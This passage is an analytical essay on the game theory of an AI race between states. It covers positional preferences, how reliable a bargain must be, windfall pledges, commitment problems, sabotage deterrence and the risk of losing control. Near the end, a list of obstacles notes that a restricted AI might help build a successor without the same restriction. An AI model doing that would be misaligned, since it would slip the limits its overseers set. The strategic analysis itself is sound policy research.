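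The thought experiment suggests why the dominance payoff might be wrong for many actors. If a state mostly wants to govern itself, equality gives it most of what it wants. It might value equality at 0.9 instead of 0.3. It would then race only if its chance of winning were above 90 percent.

A state that already leads may also see an AI transition differently from one that wants to catch up. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish the concentration of wealth and power from what they call permutation, in which who holds them in the future becomes less correlated with who holds them now. In an extreme example, everyone draws a name from an urn and takes over that person's position. On average, this benefits people who start near the bottom at the expense of those at the top. A leader that cares about rank therefore has a reason to want a deal that divides the surplus in proportion to what each side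 has now, while a challenger has a reason to refuse it.

Drexler acknowledges that concern for status limits the argument for cooperation, but thinks a vast increase in resources can reduce the problem "to some degree". Even very unequal shares could then give everyone a high standard of living. But a thousandfold increase in wealth would not create more first places or more rivals to dominate, and Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

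When rivals care about both rank and wealth, a larger prize may do little to make sharing more attractive. Suppose two identical rivals each care partly about dominance and partly about the logarithm of their resources, with both parts scored from 0 for losing to 1 for winning. Equality scores 0.3 on dominance, and the loser keeps 1 unit of resources. If the prize is 100 units and each rival has an even chance of winning it, both prefer an even split as long as dominance makes up less than 64 percent of what they care about. That limit rises to 68 percent for a prize of 10,000 units, and it never exceeds 71 percent, however large the prize.

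### Can wealth soften competition for status?

Economists call a good positional if its value to a person depends on how much of it other people have. A common way to measure this is to ask people which of two imaginary worlds they would prefer. In *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, which a reader quotes on the blog Overcoming Bias, Solnick and Hemenway (2005) asked respondents to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both worlds, so the third of respondents who chose $50,000 gave up half their real income to be ahead of others.

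Solnick and Hemenway's other question multiplied all the incomes by four. People chose between earning $200,000 while others earned $100,000 and earning $400,000 while others earned $800,000. The share choosing to earn more than others rose to 48 percent. If people valued the logarithm of their income and the ratio between their income and other people's, their answers shouldn't have changed, because every ratio is the same in both questions. The increase suggests that extra income loses its value faster than a logarithm implies, or that rank matters more to people who are already rich. Either would be a reason to doubt that a large surplus will make people care less about rank.

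Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, tested this more carefully with 1,119 Americans, each randomly assigned to one of three income levels. At the lowest level, they could choose to earn $2,000 a month while others averaged $2,300, earn $1,700 while others averaged $1,400, or earn $1,700 like everyone else. The middle and high levels doubled and quadrupled these amounts. The share choosing to earn more than others was 39.7 percent at the low level, 42.6 percent at the middle level and 45.1 percent at the high level. When the choice was about home size, the share didn't change significantly across levels, and when it was about university entrance test scores, the share fell. Wealth therefore doesn't intensify every kind of rivalry, but these results give no sign that it reduces rivalry over income.

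In comparisons between countries, too, rank seems to matter more to people with higher incomes. Akay, Martinsson and Medhin (2010), in *Does Relative Position Matter in Poor Societies?*, asked 94 poor Ethiopian farmers to make a series of choices between villages. In one choice, a farmer could earn 2,990 birr where the average was 3,900, or 2,860 where the average was 2,600. They used the choices to estimate how much of the benefit of extra income comes from being better off than others. The average share was 16 percent in the raw data and 27 percent in a statistical model. Similar studies found 28 percent among Vietnamese farmers, 45 percent among Costa Rican students and 59 to 71 percent in Sweden. These groups differ in much more than income, so the pattern is only suggestive.

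*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a survey of 1,552 people in Germany. About 33 percent chose earning 3,000 euros a month while others earned 2,000 over earning 4,000 while others earned 6,000. Respondents could also say they had no preference. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the lower income, which suggests that the question measures concern about rank.

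To estimate roughly how such preferences would affect an AI deal, we need to know how much people would pay for rank. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, estimated this from the choices of 4,934 Americans. Because respondents might hide socially awkward preferences, the researchers paid some of them for correctly predicting what most others would choose. On average, these predictions implied that people would give up 0.164 percent of their own income to lower the average income of their peers by 1 percent.

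Suppose a state had the same preference about its rival, so that its utility was log(own resources) − 0.164 × log(rival's resources). For an even split of 10,000 units with a floor of 1 unit, p* would fall from 92.5 percent to 80.5 percent. As the prize grows, p* approaches 86 percent with this concern for rank and 100 percent without it. A modest concern for rank therefore weakens the case for sharing but doesn't eliminate it. This calculation extrapolates the estimate far beyond the incomes in the experiment, which ranged only from $10,000 to $60,000.

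Participants also differed widely from the average. Some would have paid to make their peers richer, perhaps because richer neighbours can support better public services. Bottan and colleagues also found that people care mainly about looking rich. Privately knowing that one is richer than others was at most 19.3 percent as important as having others believe it. Prestige might therefore satisfy some status-seekers, and it would take far less to provide than control of most of the world's resources.

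Critics doubt that answers to hypothetical questions reveal much about real behaviour. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers structure the survey, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income instead. Bottan and colleagues cite contrary evidence, including a finding that people are more likely to move to areas with lower average incomes. Misunderstanding could also inflate the results. One Overcoming Bias reader reasoned that, because the amount of goods in the world is fixed, $50,000 buys more when everyone else has $25,000 than $100,000 does when everyone else has $200,000. The survey ruled this out by holding prices constant, but some respondents may still have reasoned this way.

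These experiments mostly concern private individuals, while an AI deal would divide resources between countries or companies. Solnick and Hemenway did ask some questions about a respondent's community or country. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* reports that people were more likely to choose being ahead for public goods than for private ones, so they may be more competitive on their country's behalf than on their own. Health and safety were among the least positional goods, but that result is about personal safety, and one person's safe car doesn't make a neighbour's more dangerous. A rival's military strength can make a country less safe, so governments may have to compete over security even if their citizens don't care about rank.

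## When losing means subjugation and the bargain may fail

A government with no wish to dominate anyone might still race for advanced AI because it fears what a victorious rival would do to it. This fear combines the belief that losing would be terrible with the belief that the rival would break any agreement. The first belief alone is a reason not to race, because racing risks defeat. The fear supports racing only if the government also distrusts its rival to keep an agreement to share.

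### The security argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the argument in 2024. In the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher quotes him at length before disagreeing. Aschenbrenner thinks governments worried enough about AI to want a safety treaty would also realise that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He expects arms control to be "extremely unstable", since each side would be tempted to break the agreement and reach superintelligence first, and would fear that the other was about to do the same.

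The same essay quotes Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. "You can build nuclear weapons but not use them", Ash writes, so a country under attack can retaliate with weapons it already has. But people who worry about AI safety believe superintelligence is dangerous as soon as it exists, so for them, in Ash's words, making it and firing it "are the same action". A country that keeps to a treaty therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds a superintelligence and manages to control it.

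Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. But they add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home, and that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could win without provoking China into a preventive war. He wants the United States to gain a clear lead and then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. China would then have to trust a much stronger rival, which Aschenbrenner thinks America should never have to do.

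### A worse defeat makes a secure share more attractive

In the running example, two rivals can take 5,000 units each or race for all 10,000. The less an actor with logarithmic utility would keep after losing, the higher its chance of winning must be before it gives up the guaranteed half. If the loser keeps 1,000 units, the actor prefers the even split unless its chance of winning is above a threshold, p*, of 70 percent. The threshold rises to 85 percent if the loser keeps 100 units, and to 92.5 percent if it keeps only 1 unit.

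For an actor with linear utility over resources, the threshold rises only from 44 percent with a floor of 1,000 units to 50 percent with a floor of 1. However, such an actor could still dread subjugation for reasons unrelated to resources, such as the loss of self-rule. If it considered subjugation as bad as a loss of 10,000 units, its threshold would be 75 percent. At 90,000 units, the threshold would be 95 percent.

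Some people have held views at least this strong. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, according to which the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. The slogan is a poor argument for racing if a secure share is available, because a race for superintelligence at even odds has a 50 percent chance of ending in defeat, and a secure share has none.

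### How reliable the bargain has to be

Real agreements are never perfectly secure. Let d be the reliability of the bargain, the probability that an actor which holds back actually receives its share. If the rival breaks the agreement, suppose the actor is left with the loser's floor, L. Holding back is then worth

d × u(sR) + (1 − d) × u(L),

and racing is worth

p × u(R) + (1 − p) × u(L).

Subtracting u(L) from both and dividing by u(R) − u(L) turns the first into d × p* and the second into p. So holding back is at least as good as racing when

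d ≥ p / p*.

The table gives the reliability an actor needs before it should accept an even split of 10,000 units, with a floor of 1 unit.

| Actor's chance of winning | Linear | Square root | Logarithm | Subjugation unbearable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 43% | 32% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 54% | 50% |
| 70% | No deal is reliable enough | 99% | 76% | 70% |
| 90% | No deal is reliable enough | No deal is reliable enough | 97% | 90% |

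At even odds of winning the race, a logarithmic actor should accept a deal that it thinks is only slightly more likely to hold than to fail. A linear actor needs to be practically certain that the deal will hold, and even full certainty is not quite enough, because the race is worth 5,000.5 units on average and the share is worth 5,000.

In the last column, subjugation is so bad that p* is almost 100 percent, and the condition becomes d ≥ p. The actor chooses whichever path is less likely to end in subjugation, regardless of the size of the surplus or the shape of the utility curve above the floor. Two advisers who both dread subjugation this much can therefore disagree about racing only if they estimate the two probabilities differently. An adviser who thinks the country has a 60 percent chance of winning and the rival a 40 percent chance of keeping its word should recommend racing, while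 one who reverses the two figures should recommend the bargain.

A worse floor lowers the reliability that an actor should demand. For an actor with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, the requirement falls from 72 percent with a floor of 1,000 units to 54 percent with a floor of 1. But it never falls below the actor's own chance of winning, however generous the offer. An actor with a 70 percent chance of winning should race unless it thinks the rival's promise is at least 70 percent reliable, even if the rival promises the entire prize.

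The formula assumes that betrayal is no worse than an ordinary defeat, but if Ash is right, it could be worse. Suppose a country that races and loses keeps 100 units because it has advanced AI, while one that gives up its AI programme and is then betrayed keeps only 1. At even odds of winning the race, a logarithmic actor has an expected utility of 3 from racing and 3.70 × d from holding back, where d is the probability that the deal holds. The deal must therefore be at least 81 percent likely to hold for holding back to be as good as racing. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting both sides keep their researchers and chips, though that would make it easier to break out of the agreement.

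*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies to Ash with a different model, in which the alternative to racing is that neither side builds superintelligence. If the winner is likely enough to lose control of its AI, each side would rather pause as long as the other does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but might each settle for a rabbit alone. The severity of losing doesn't affect whether a mutual pause is stable, because a side that breaks the pause while its rival complies doesn't risk losing the race. The paper concludes that the hard part is verification and assurance. The reliability condition supports the same conclusion, since it makes the decision depend on how much each side can trust the other.

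### Promising something to the loser

A likely winner can raise the minimum the loser would receive by promising in advance to share some of its gains. The best-known proposal for companies is the windfall clause, a pledge to share extraordinary profits.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to an existing model of competition between AI firms. In the model, safety precautions slow a firm down, and firms take fewer of them the worse they consider a rival's victory. "Enmity" measures how bad they consider it, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.8, a firm considers a rival's victory 80 percent as bad as a disaster that destroys everything of value. When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

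For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner has a 25 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If all the firms pledge half of any windfall to causes they value as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity falls to 0.4 and the chance doubles to 50 percent. The improvement is smaller if firms care less about the causes.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies similar reasoning to countries. It suggests that leading AI states could promise others a share of their financial windfalls and useful technologies, which would make losing seem less harmful. If the promise is credible, another state might gain more by cutting its own AI investments and accepting the benefits than by entering a risky race.

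Whether this works depends on who receives the benefits. Promising them to every loser, even one that raced, makes losing less bad but also weakens the reason not to race. If the loser gets 100 units whether or not it raced, a logarithmic actor's threshold for accepting an even split falls from 92.5 to 85 percent, and the reliability it requires at even odds rises from 54 to 59 percent. If the loser gets 1,000 units, the threshold is 70 percent and the required reliability is 72 percent.

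A promise made only to countries that stop racing has a different effect. Suppose a country with logarithmic utility has a 10 percent chance of winning. Racing has an expected utility of 0.4, while a guaranteed 100 units has a utility of 2, so the country should stop if it thinks the promise has more than a 20 percent chance of being kept. If it would receive the 100 units even after racing and losing, racing would have an expected utility of about 2.2, more than the 2 from stopping, and it would keep racing. A country with linear utility and the same odds would race in both cases, since racing is worth about 1,001 units to it even without the promise.

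The form of the benefit also matters. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology could narrow the gap between the leading and lagging states, which might encourage the laggard to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. They also point out that a leading state could break its promise, leaving recipients who had planned around the benefits more vulnerable and dependent than before. A country that had closed its AI programme in exchange for payments would be especially exposed.

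Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledges take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm is bound while its rivals stay out. This helps firms coordinate on joining, but they must also trust the winner to pay. In the model, firms seldom want to withdraw after they learn each other's capabilities, but these firms are still competing and still benefit from a safer race. A firm that has already won has no such reason to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge the concern that it might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

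### When the weaker side would rather attack

Besides racing or accepting a deal, the weaker side might try to destroy the leader's AI programme. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country that falls behind has a strong incentive to attack, because this may be its last chance to prevent permanent military domination.

Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of winning the race, which would give it 10,000 units. An attack would have a 60 percent chance of success. A successful attack would leave the country with 5 units, and a failed one would leave it with 1, the same as losing the race. The table gives the certainty equivalent of each option.

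| Utility | Keep racing | Attack | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,001 | 3.4 | Race |
| Square root | 119 | 3.0 | Race |
| Logarithm | 2.5 | 2.6 | Attack, narrowly |
| γ = 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | Attack |

The logarithmic country prefers attacking, with an expected utility of 0.42, to racing, with 0.40. The linear country would never give up a 10 percent chance of 10,000 units for an extra 4. Concave utility can therefore make countries willing to start a war as well as to share, because both choices give up a small chance of an enormous prize for a better chance of avoiding the worst outcome. A country with γ = 2 would rather attack than race unless its chance of winning were above 48 percent.

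The logarithmic result is very sensitive to its assumptions. The country would keep racing if its chance of winning were 11 percent instead of 10, or if the attack had only a 55 percent chance of success. Retaliation matters even more. If it left the country with a tenth of a unit after a failed attack, the expected utility of attacking would fall from 0.42 to 0.02.

A modest guarantee also prevents the attack. If the leader guarantees 1 percent of the total, or 100 units, the logarithmic country gets a utility of 2, nearly five times what it can expect from attacking. It needs only 21 percent confidence in the guarantee to do as well as it would by attacking, provided that a broken promise leaves it no worse off than a failed attack would. A country with γ = 2 needs 48 percent confidence. One that finds subjugation unbearable needs at least 60 percent, because attacking gives it a 60 percent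 chance of escaping subjugation.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could offer such reassurance. It uses "trampling" to mean using AI-enabled dominance to threaten another country's survival. If adversaries are unsure whether such dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would then trample them, a moderate increase in their confidence that they won't be trampled could be enough to prevent a war. The reassurance might only need to last until they caught up or found another source of strength.

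It's hard to say how likely such an attack is. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to fight over it. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think states might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

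### Why a leader might break its word

A bargain can also fail because one side will later have reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and treats it as one of the main reasons rational states fight even though some peaceful division would suit them both. Powell showed in 2006 that a large enough shift in power can cause war even if both sides know everything about each other. The rising side can't credibly promise to remain content with its present share, so the declining side may prefer to fight before it weakens further. Goldstein expects this problem to be particularly severe with AI, because capabilities can improve in sudden jumps and AI systems may help improve themselves.

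In the running example, a leader with logarithmic utility should break an even split once its chance of winning a race passes 92.5 percent. The threshold is 70 percent for a leader with square-root utility and 50 percent for one with linear utility.

Even with this wide margin for a logarithmic leader, an agreement to share can merely postpone the race. Suppose two rivals with even odds agree to split everything equally, but both continue their research until one of them is certain to win a race. At some point, one side's chance must pass 92.5 percent, and that side will then break the agreement. Each is equally likely to be that side, so each still has a 50 percent chance of winning overall.

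An unenforced agreement is therefore worth no more than a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly criticises voluntary pauses for leaving each side's payoffs unchanged. A bargain can last only if it keeps the odds within the range where both sides prefer it, or makes breaking it much less rewarding.

Patell and Guest also identify a "type shift" problem. A government that sincerely intends to respect its rivals may be replaced by a more aggressive one, or may change its aims once it has overwhelming power. Evidence about its present intentions is therefore a weak guide to how the country would behave after winning.

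### Balanced growth and staged terms

One approach is to prevent either side from getting too far ahead. In its essay on early deals, Forethought suggests that the United States and China could agree to grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Arms control provides partial precedents. The SALT and START treaties relied on satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides would stay vulnerable to retaliation.

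How precise the balance must be depends on the shape of utility. If secret progress raised one side's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, a leader with linear or square-root utility would break an even split, but one with logarithmic utility would keep it. If both rivals had logarithmic utility, inspectors could therefore miss a fairly large advantage without the agreement collapsing. But they might not have time to catch a breakthrough that took one side from 80 percent to near certainty. Forethought worries that the key technologies could be easy to develop in secret and difficult to monitor.

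The rivals could also renegotiate in stages, so that a side that pulls ahead can ask for more instead of walking away. Suppose two rivals with logarithmic utility start with even odds, and one has a 90 percent chance of winning when they renegotiate. The new terms give each side its certainty equivalent plus half of the remaining surplus, so the leader gets 6,989 units and the other side gets 3,011. Since neither knows beforehand which will lead, the arrangement is worth as much to each as 4,587 guaranteed units, only slightly less than the 5,000 each would get from a permanent even split.

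If one side instead reaches 99 percent before they renegotiate, the arrangement is worth only 2,052 units to each, and at 99.9 percent it is worth 680. All these figures are well above the race's 100 units, but they depend on the leader agreeing to divide the surplus equally. If a leader with a 90 percent chance took the whole surplus, the arrangement would be worth just 158 units. Forethought adds that when both sides know a deal will soon expire, they may race to strengthen their bargaining positions, which could make the original deal collapse.

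### Making promises binding

Governments usually back their promises with their reputations, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit, and other states can't do much to punish a country that no longer needs them.

Spending money to demonstrate good intentions wouldn't help rivals distinguish a peaceful country from an aggressive one, because an aggressive country would spend just as much to look peaceful. A peaceful country that is about to gain a decisive advantage wants to avoid being attacked before then, but an aggressive country wants this even more because it plans to use the advantage.

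Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about escrow, in which an independent third party holds valuable assets that a country forfeits if it breaks the agreement. It is difficult to find enough assets to put at stake. In the running example, a leader certain of victory gains 5,000 units by breaking an even split, but everything it owns today is worth 10 units, or 0.2 percent of what it would take to deter it. The deposit would therefore have to grow with the economy. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of a country's AI chips abroad, where it could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. A country powerful enough to overpower its rivals might also recover the chips by force, although it would then have to attack both the host and its victim at once.

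Laws could slow down a decision to attack. Patell and Guest discuss giving the US Congress more control over first strikes, but such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might fall outside that definition because it could end sooner and involve no soldiers.

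AI itself might make stronger commitments possible. Forethought suggests that each country could build the terms of the agreement into its AI systems, which would enforce them even against that country. The two sides could also create an impartial military force controlled by jointly designed AI. In the past, any world police force strong enough to do its job would have been an irresistible target for capture, but Forethought thinks that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

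Patell and Guest consider a related idea, in which American AI systems would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. They list several obstacles:

- Developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse particular kinds of request.
- Rivals would need to confirm that the known systems behave as promised and that no secret ones exist.
- An AI that never helps with an attack could still invent technologies that people then use for one.
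- The AI might help to build a successor without the same restriction.

A restriction that survived every new generation would solve the last problem, but would also make mistakes in the original terms very hard to correct. Patell and Guest judge that credible restraint is difficult when a country is certain to gain a decisive advantage alone, and that it may require major policy efforts combined with technical breakthroughs.

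### Joint development

Goldstein and Salib want to eliminate the lead itself. They consider disarmament unrealistic for AI because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up its benefits for science, medicine and the economy, whereas one that builds fewer nuclear missiles can spend the money on housing or health care. But copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up immediately by handing over a copy of its best model and keeping the original.

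Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, so that neither country secretly keeps a better model for itself. Both governments would direct their AI investments into the joint laboratory and help it attract the best researchers, so that it stayed ahead of all competitors. It would develop one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival.

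This proposal relies less on promises than an agreement to divide the surplus later would. Each country would receive its share as the laboratory produced new models, so neither would have to hand over a fortune after winning. The odds would also stay close to even, well inside the range where a rival with logarithmic utility prefers to cooperate. Two rivals with linear utility would be nearly indifferent between the laboratory and a race, so a small advantage could tempt either to leave.

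The arrangement would still need a lot of verification. If one country's secret national project overtook the joint laboratory, membership would no longer protect the other country. Researchers could also take what they had learned at the laboratory back to such a project. Dividing computing power fairly would require each country to know how many chips the other had.

The two governments might also disagree about what the AI should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that if two nations can't agree on a policy for a jointly owned AI, building separate systems may look more attractive, which could lead to an arms race. The paper's first author hopes to prevent this by developing AI designs better suited to joint ownership. Goldstein and Salib's two versions avoid some of the disagreement by letting each country adapt the model to its own political values. But each country would then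 have its own powerful AI, which it could use to start a new race if cooperation ended.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring a leader by threatening its AI programme. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, perhaps by covertly disrupting the training of its models or physically damaging its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count MAIM as racing, because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. They explain that supporters think such threats are less expensive and less likely to fail than a huge investment in racing.

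In theory, even an unreliable threat could sustain a bargain. Suppose a leader is certain it would win a race without interference, but successful sabotage would return both sides to the 10 units they have today. A leader with logarithmic utility should keep an even split if it thinks sabotage has more than a 10 percent chance of success. That threshold falls to 0.1 percent for a leader with γ = 2 and rises to about 50 percent for one with linear utility. Actors with strongly diminishing returns gain little from the second half of the prize, so a small risk of losing the first half is enough to deter them.

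Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Progress in AI has no obvious threshold that would justify an attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. A state might also reach superintelligence before its rival acted, and then be able to prevent the attack.

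Mazarr is most worried that MAIM would make war more likely. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack because of a misunderstanding, even if its rival was keeping the bargain. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. MAIM would instead keep both sides ready to strike first.

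He recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while making those programmes harder to destroy and their societies better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that neither side suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. If he is wrong, the promise would face the same commitment problem as any other. The defences would still help, because they would improve the loser's worst possible outcome without depending on the winner's goodwill. They would also make a preventive attack less likely to succeed. In the earlier example, the weaker country with logarithmic utility would keep racing rather than attack if its attack had less than a 57 percent chance of success.

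## Catastrophe risk and the payoffs assumed in AI race models

The comparison between a share and a race has so far assumed that somebody wins. But the winner might lose control of its own AI, and then both sides would lose. Let q be the probability of this catastrophe. If an actor considers it exactly as bad as losing to its rival, the actor gains from racing only if it comes first and also keeps control, which has a probability of p(1 − q). Racing is then better than a secure share only if

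p(1 − q) > p*.

In the running example, two rivals can either race for 10,000 units, with the loser keeping 1 unit, or take 5,000 each. An actor with logarithmic utility has a p* of 92.5 percent, so even if it were certain to come first, it should take half if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 7.5 percent. That threshold is about 30 percent with square-root utility and 50 percent with linear utility.

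To a linear actor, a 20 percent chance of losing everything is as bad as being certain to lose a fifth of the prize. A logarithmic actor finds the chance far worse. If it were sure to win a 10,000-unit prize but the race were sure to destroy a fifth of it, the actor would have 8,000 units left and would still prefer racing to getting half the original prize. If the race instead had a 20 percent chance of leaving everyone with 1 unit and otherwise left the prize intact, racing would be worth only as much to the actor as a guaranteed 1,585 units.

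### A catastrophe worse than defeat

A defeated country would probably still have people living in it, whereas an AI catastrophe might kill everyone. Suppose catastrophe is worse than losing by k times as much as winning is better than losing. The share is then the better choice once q is greater than

(p − p*) / (p + k).

The table gives this limit for an actor that is certain to come first.

| How much worse catastrophe is than losing (k) | Linear | Square root | Logarithm |
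|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equally bad) | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 3.8% |
| 9 | 5% | 3.0% | 0.75% |
| 99 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

A linear actor that thinks catastrophe is much worse than defeat (k = 9) is more cautious than a logarithmic actor that thinks the two are equally bad. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make an actor more cautious, just as diminishing returns can.

The value of k has to be set separately from the utility curve. If extinction were treated as having zero resources, an actor with logarithmic utility would consider it infinitely bad and refuse any risk of it, however small. Nobody behaves like this, so models usually assign extinction a finite value instead.

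### When the joint project is risky too

Catastrophe risk favours sharing only to the extent that racing is more dangerous than a joint project, because two rivals that agree to share still have to build the AI and could also lose control of it. If the joint project is as dangerous as the race, the risk cancels out and the actor should race whenever p is above p*, as it would with no risk.

Suppose the joint project has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and catastrophe is as bad as losing. A logarithmic actor that is certain to come first should share if the race has more than a 16.8 percent chance of catastrophe. For a linear actor, the threshold is 55 percent. If k is 9, these thresholds fall to 10.7 and 14.5 percent, so sharing would be the better choice for either actor even if it were only slightly safer than racing. A joint project might be safer because its members don't have to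 race each other, but if it still had outside competitors, they would feel some of the same pressure to hurry.

The rivals could also build nothing and stay at 10 units each. If catastrophe is only as bad as losing, a logarithmic actor prefers the joint project to building nothing as long as the project's risk of catastrophe is below 73 percent. Logarithmic utility can therefore strongly favor sharing without giving much reason for caution. If k is 9, the limit is 6.8 percent for the logarithmic actor and 5.3 percent for the linear one, so the shape of utility hardly affects whether to build.

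### Models of cutting corners

Most formal models of AI races don't include the option of an agreed share, which limits how much difference concave utility can make. If an actor can only win everything or lose everything, every shape of utility leads to the same choice. Curvature matters only if some possible outcome lies between those two, such as a tolerable defeat or the present situation.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that Bova and colleagues later extended with a windfall pledge. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and avoids disaster with probability s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster at 0.

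When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each balances two effects. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects are equal when

s = μ / (e × n),

and if this exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, it is zero. More information can make things worse: if two teams with maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

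Enmity cannot exceed 1 in this model, so no team considers a rival's victory worse than disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer disaster, but leave them out.

Concave utility would make these teams safer if losing were better than disaster. Suppose the winner has 10,000 units, the loser keeps 100, and disaster is as bad as having 1. A team with logarithmic utility then values losing half as much as winning, so enmity is 0.5 and there are no disasters in the two-team example. A team with linear utility values losing only 1 percent as much as winning, so enmity is 0.99 and the chance of disaster is still about 49 percent. If the loser kept only 1 unit, enmity would be 1 for both kinds of team.

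### The prisoner's dilemma

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

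Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if the value of this improvement is greater than the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the loss from catastrophe risk is low enough, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the loss is higher, each country holds back if it expects the other to hold back, but accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate. This is partly because the loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by accelerating when its rival already is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

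In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brings high returns in the meantime.

We can see the effect of curvature by replacing the fixed cost with a probability that acceleration leaves both countries with 1 unit. If x is 0.3, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, a country should accelerate alone when this risk is below about 29 percent, whether its utility is linear or logarithmic. If the loser gets 1,000 units instead, the limit falls to 25 percent for a country with linear utility but to only 5 percent for one with logarithmic utility. With diminishing returns, a tolerable outcome for the loser therefore makes the dilemma much easier to escape.

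RAND's later paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic about ordinary competition. It begins with a game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. AGI-related "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a first strike each make the situation more unstable. Only cumulative existential and systemic risks create conditions that could support cooperation.

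If every combination of choices leads to a definite result, a prisoner's dilemma depends only on how each side ranks the four results. Making utility over growth more concave doesn't change the ranking, so it can't remove the dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn readers not to read much into the numbers in their matrices beyond their order. But when the results are uncertain, the ranking is not enough, because each side also has to know how much worse catastrophe is than defeat.

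### When a mutual pause becomes stable

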